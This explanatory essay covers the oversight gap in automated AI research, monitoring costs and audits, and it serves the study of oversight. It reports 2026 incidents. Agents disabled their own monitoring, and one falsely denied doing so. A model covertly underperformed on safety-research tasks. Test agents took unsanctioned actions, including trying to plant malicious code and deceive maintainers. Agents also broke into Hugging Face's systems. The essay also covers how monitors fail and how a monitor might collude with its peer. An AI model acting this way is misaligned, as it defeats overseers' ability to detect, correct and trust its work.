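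People's lead over AI in research taste may be shrinking. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a choice that sent a session off course, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model to the researchers' choices 51% of the time, and those of the best April 2026 model 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judging model preferred the AI's suggestion only about 20% of the time. If all choices fall into these two groups, the April model would beat the researchers overall only if more than two-thirds of their choices were poor.

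In another Anthropic project, AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had taken a week to close about 23% of the gap between the weaker model's performance and the stronger one's potential. The agents closed 97% over a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000 in computing, though the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. People chose the problem and decided how to score the answers. It made sense to keep them in those roles, because a scoring mistake would have misdirected everything the agents did.

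### Where a mistake can go unseen

Safety testing also takes judgment, so it might stay with people for the same reason that choosing experiments does. Chan and colleagues note that safety research may be harder to speed up than other AI research because safety is harder to measure. If so, people would keep doing safety work for longer under the O-ring models.

But the company gets different feedback from choosing experiments than from testing safety. A badly chosen experiment wastes computing time, which managers will notice. If a safety test misses a fault, the model passes and the release goes ahead on schedule. The company may also bear only part of any harm that follows, so it has less reason to put its best people on safety testing.

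Monitoring also uses computing time that could go to experiments. OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% to the computing the company needs during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. With a fixed computing budget, a company that adds this much monitoring can do about a sixth less development work.

Missed faults matter more if later models inherit them. Suppose each new model has a 5% chance of acquiring a hidden fault if its predecessor had none, and always inherits a fault that its predecessor had. Tests before release catch some faults, and the company repairs those.

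| Catch rate of the tests | Share of released models with a fault, no inheritance | Share in the long run, with inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 31% |

Faults passed from one model to the next accumulate when tests are poor. They hardly matter when tests are good, because a fault missed in one model will probably be caught in the next. The inputs are invented, but tests are more likely to have a low catch rate if the faulty model helped write them.

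### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and using that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing AI's work for errors. The oversight gap is then

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Having the ability to oversee the work isn't enough to close the gap, because a company may decide that using it costs too much. Automation can push the gap in either direction:

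| | How automation could narrow the gap | How automation could widen it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Less coding leaves more time for review | Companies employ fewer researchers |
| Understanding | Agents leave detailed logs | Researchers lose touch with the code, and results become harder to follow |
| Errors | More capable AI may make fewer | People may find AI's errors harder to notice |
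| Amount at stake | – | There is more work to review, and each decision may matter more |

The time saved on coding is another example of the focus mechanism, and it narrows the gap only if researchers spend it on oversight. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers may instead spend it on making models more capable, which would increase the need for oversight. Some staff may already be losing their understanding of their own work. One Anthropic employee wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

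Headcount is a poor measure of the gap. As Chan and colleagues note, bottleneck tasks can keep researchers in demand until automation is complete, so a company might keep all its researchers while they check less and less.

The most direct measure they propose is the share of AI-written work that turns out to be defective, broken down by how closely people reviewed it and how serious the defects were. Companies would also record when they found each defect. But they can count only the defects they find. If reviewers find 20 defects and another 5 are found after release, the reviewers seem to have caught 80%. If 25 more are never found, the reviewers actually caught 40%.

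A company can get around this by planting faults. If reviewers find 12 of 30 planted faults, their catch rate is probably nearer 40% than 80%, provided the planted faults resemble real ones. Chan and colleagues propose a similar test for monitoring systems, in which the company instructs an agent to sabotage research in a closed environment and counts how often its monitors detect the sabotage. They also suggest tracking how researchers spend their time, which actions AI may take without approval, and how often agents try to undermine real research. Companies may not want to publish these figures, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of them in confidence.

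### What went wrong in 2026

Companies have disclosed incidents that show what some of these figures might include. In October, OpenAI described two agents that took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them. One then falsely told its user that it hadn't, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it didn't yet have a satisfying explanation. It had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

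Monitoring is easy to lose in this way because the agent's task can succeed without it. A programmer who checks only whether the new software works will not notice that the monitoring is missing.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that on matched coding tasks, the company's GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when framed as capabilities research. The model didn't disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. An earlier model had shown essentially no gap. OpenAI associated the drop with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and said that for many of these tasks an open refusal would arguably have been right.

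A supervisor reading one piece of work could hardly have noticed this, since research often fails for ordinary reasons. An 80% chance of detecting a gap that size would require about 490 graded items of each kind, assuming the items were independent. Someone has to compare results across many tasks, as with the faulty mammogram software update.

Approving an agent's steps one by one can fail for a similar reason. OpenAI paused internal use of another model after incidents in which each step could look acceptable but the whole sequence led to a result nobody would have approved. It then rebuilt its safeguards to follow whole sequences of actions.

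On July 28, 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a test of hacking skills. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people or organizations, in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and deceive its maintainers.

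One of those maintainers, who wasn't part of any check AISI had arranged, refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". AISI staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behavior had begun three days earlier. AISI's general security monitoring wasn't designed to track the test as it ran.

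AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some safeguards, and in some runs faulty instructions made the task seem impossible by legitimate means. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that this incident and similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during evaluations, not in ordinary commercial use. That may reassure customers somewhat, but it is less reassuring for AI companies because they have to run such tests on every new model and often weaken safeguards to do so.

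Disclosure is mostly voluntary. By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) in September that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover such events. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points to aviation, where formal systems collect reports of near misses as well as accidents so that investigators can look for patterns. A near miss like AISI's would be useful in such a system because it shows which check worked and how close it came to failing.

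### Outside assessors, waiting periods and audits

AI companies have responded partly by bringing in outsiders. Anthropic has given six staff from the research organization METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). OpenAI has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

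Outside assessors don't depend on the next release for their careers, so they may notice things that employees overlook or would rather not report. But they can't check much of the work themselves. Six people reading one agent interaction a minute, for 2,000 hours a year each, would read 720,000 in a year, a small fraction of the tens of millions that OpenAI's monitor has reviewed. Assessors can use their time better by testing the company's checks.

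Independence is also an issue inside companies. OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and moved its work on biological and cyber risks into the teams that build the systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* points out that this puts the analysis closer to the engineering, and that a central team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten. But an assessor who reports to the people building a model may find it harder to delay it.

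Anthropic is also trying a waiting period. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei said the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The wait gives staff a chance to find a fault before the model can pass it on to its successors. How much this helps depends partly on how many test sessions they run and whether they recognize a fault when it appears. If a fault appears once in 10,000 sessions, 50,000 test sessions have a 99% chance of producing it at least once. If it appears once in a million sessions, the chance is about 5%.

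Amodei also announced a longer wait, delaying initial training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The six weeks could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses them to find faults in its own systems.

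External audits are just beginning. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before the standards are set. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

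### Can faster AI checking close the gap?

Optimists think AI can check AI's work as fast as it is produced. A monitor can read every action an agent takes, at any hour, and agents leave far more detailed records than people do. Watching human researchers that closely would be neither practical nor acceptable.

There is some evidence that AI review works for ordinary software faults. Anthropic now has Claude review proposed changes to its code. In a retrospective test, Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. People had missed all of these bugs, so catching a third is a real gain, but Claude would still have missed most of them. A subtle fault in how a model behaves is also harder to define than a programming bug.

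A monitor may also share the faults of the model it watches. Google DeepMind's plan for controlling its agents includes AI "supervisors" that review an agent's reasoning, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026). Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Axios that if a monitor protects its peer by not flagging failures, "the entire oversight architecture breaks". This kind of review also depends on how much the written reasoning reveals. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals substantially less about possible misbehavior than that of earlier models, Fortune reports.

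People still have to review what the monitor flags, and most of it will be harmless. According to Axios, most of the incidents DeepMind's monitoring had flagged by June came from agents misunderstanding instructions. Suppose a monitor checks 10 million interactions, of which ten are serious. It catches nine of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless ones. Reviewers get about 10,000 alerts, which would take over 800 hours at five minutes each, and only about one in 1,100 is serious. They would be watching for rare events, which people do badly.

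In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A security tool had flagged suspicious activity on June 27, but OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A faster monitor would have helped little unless someone also had the time to investigate and the authority to stop the agents.
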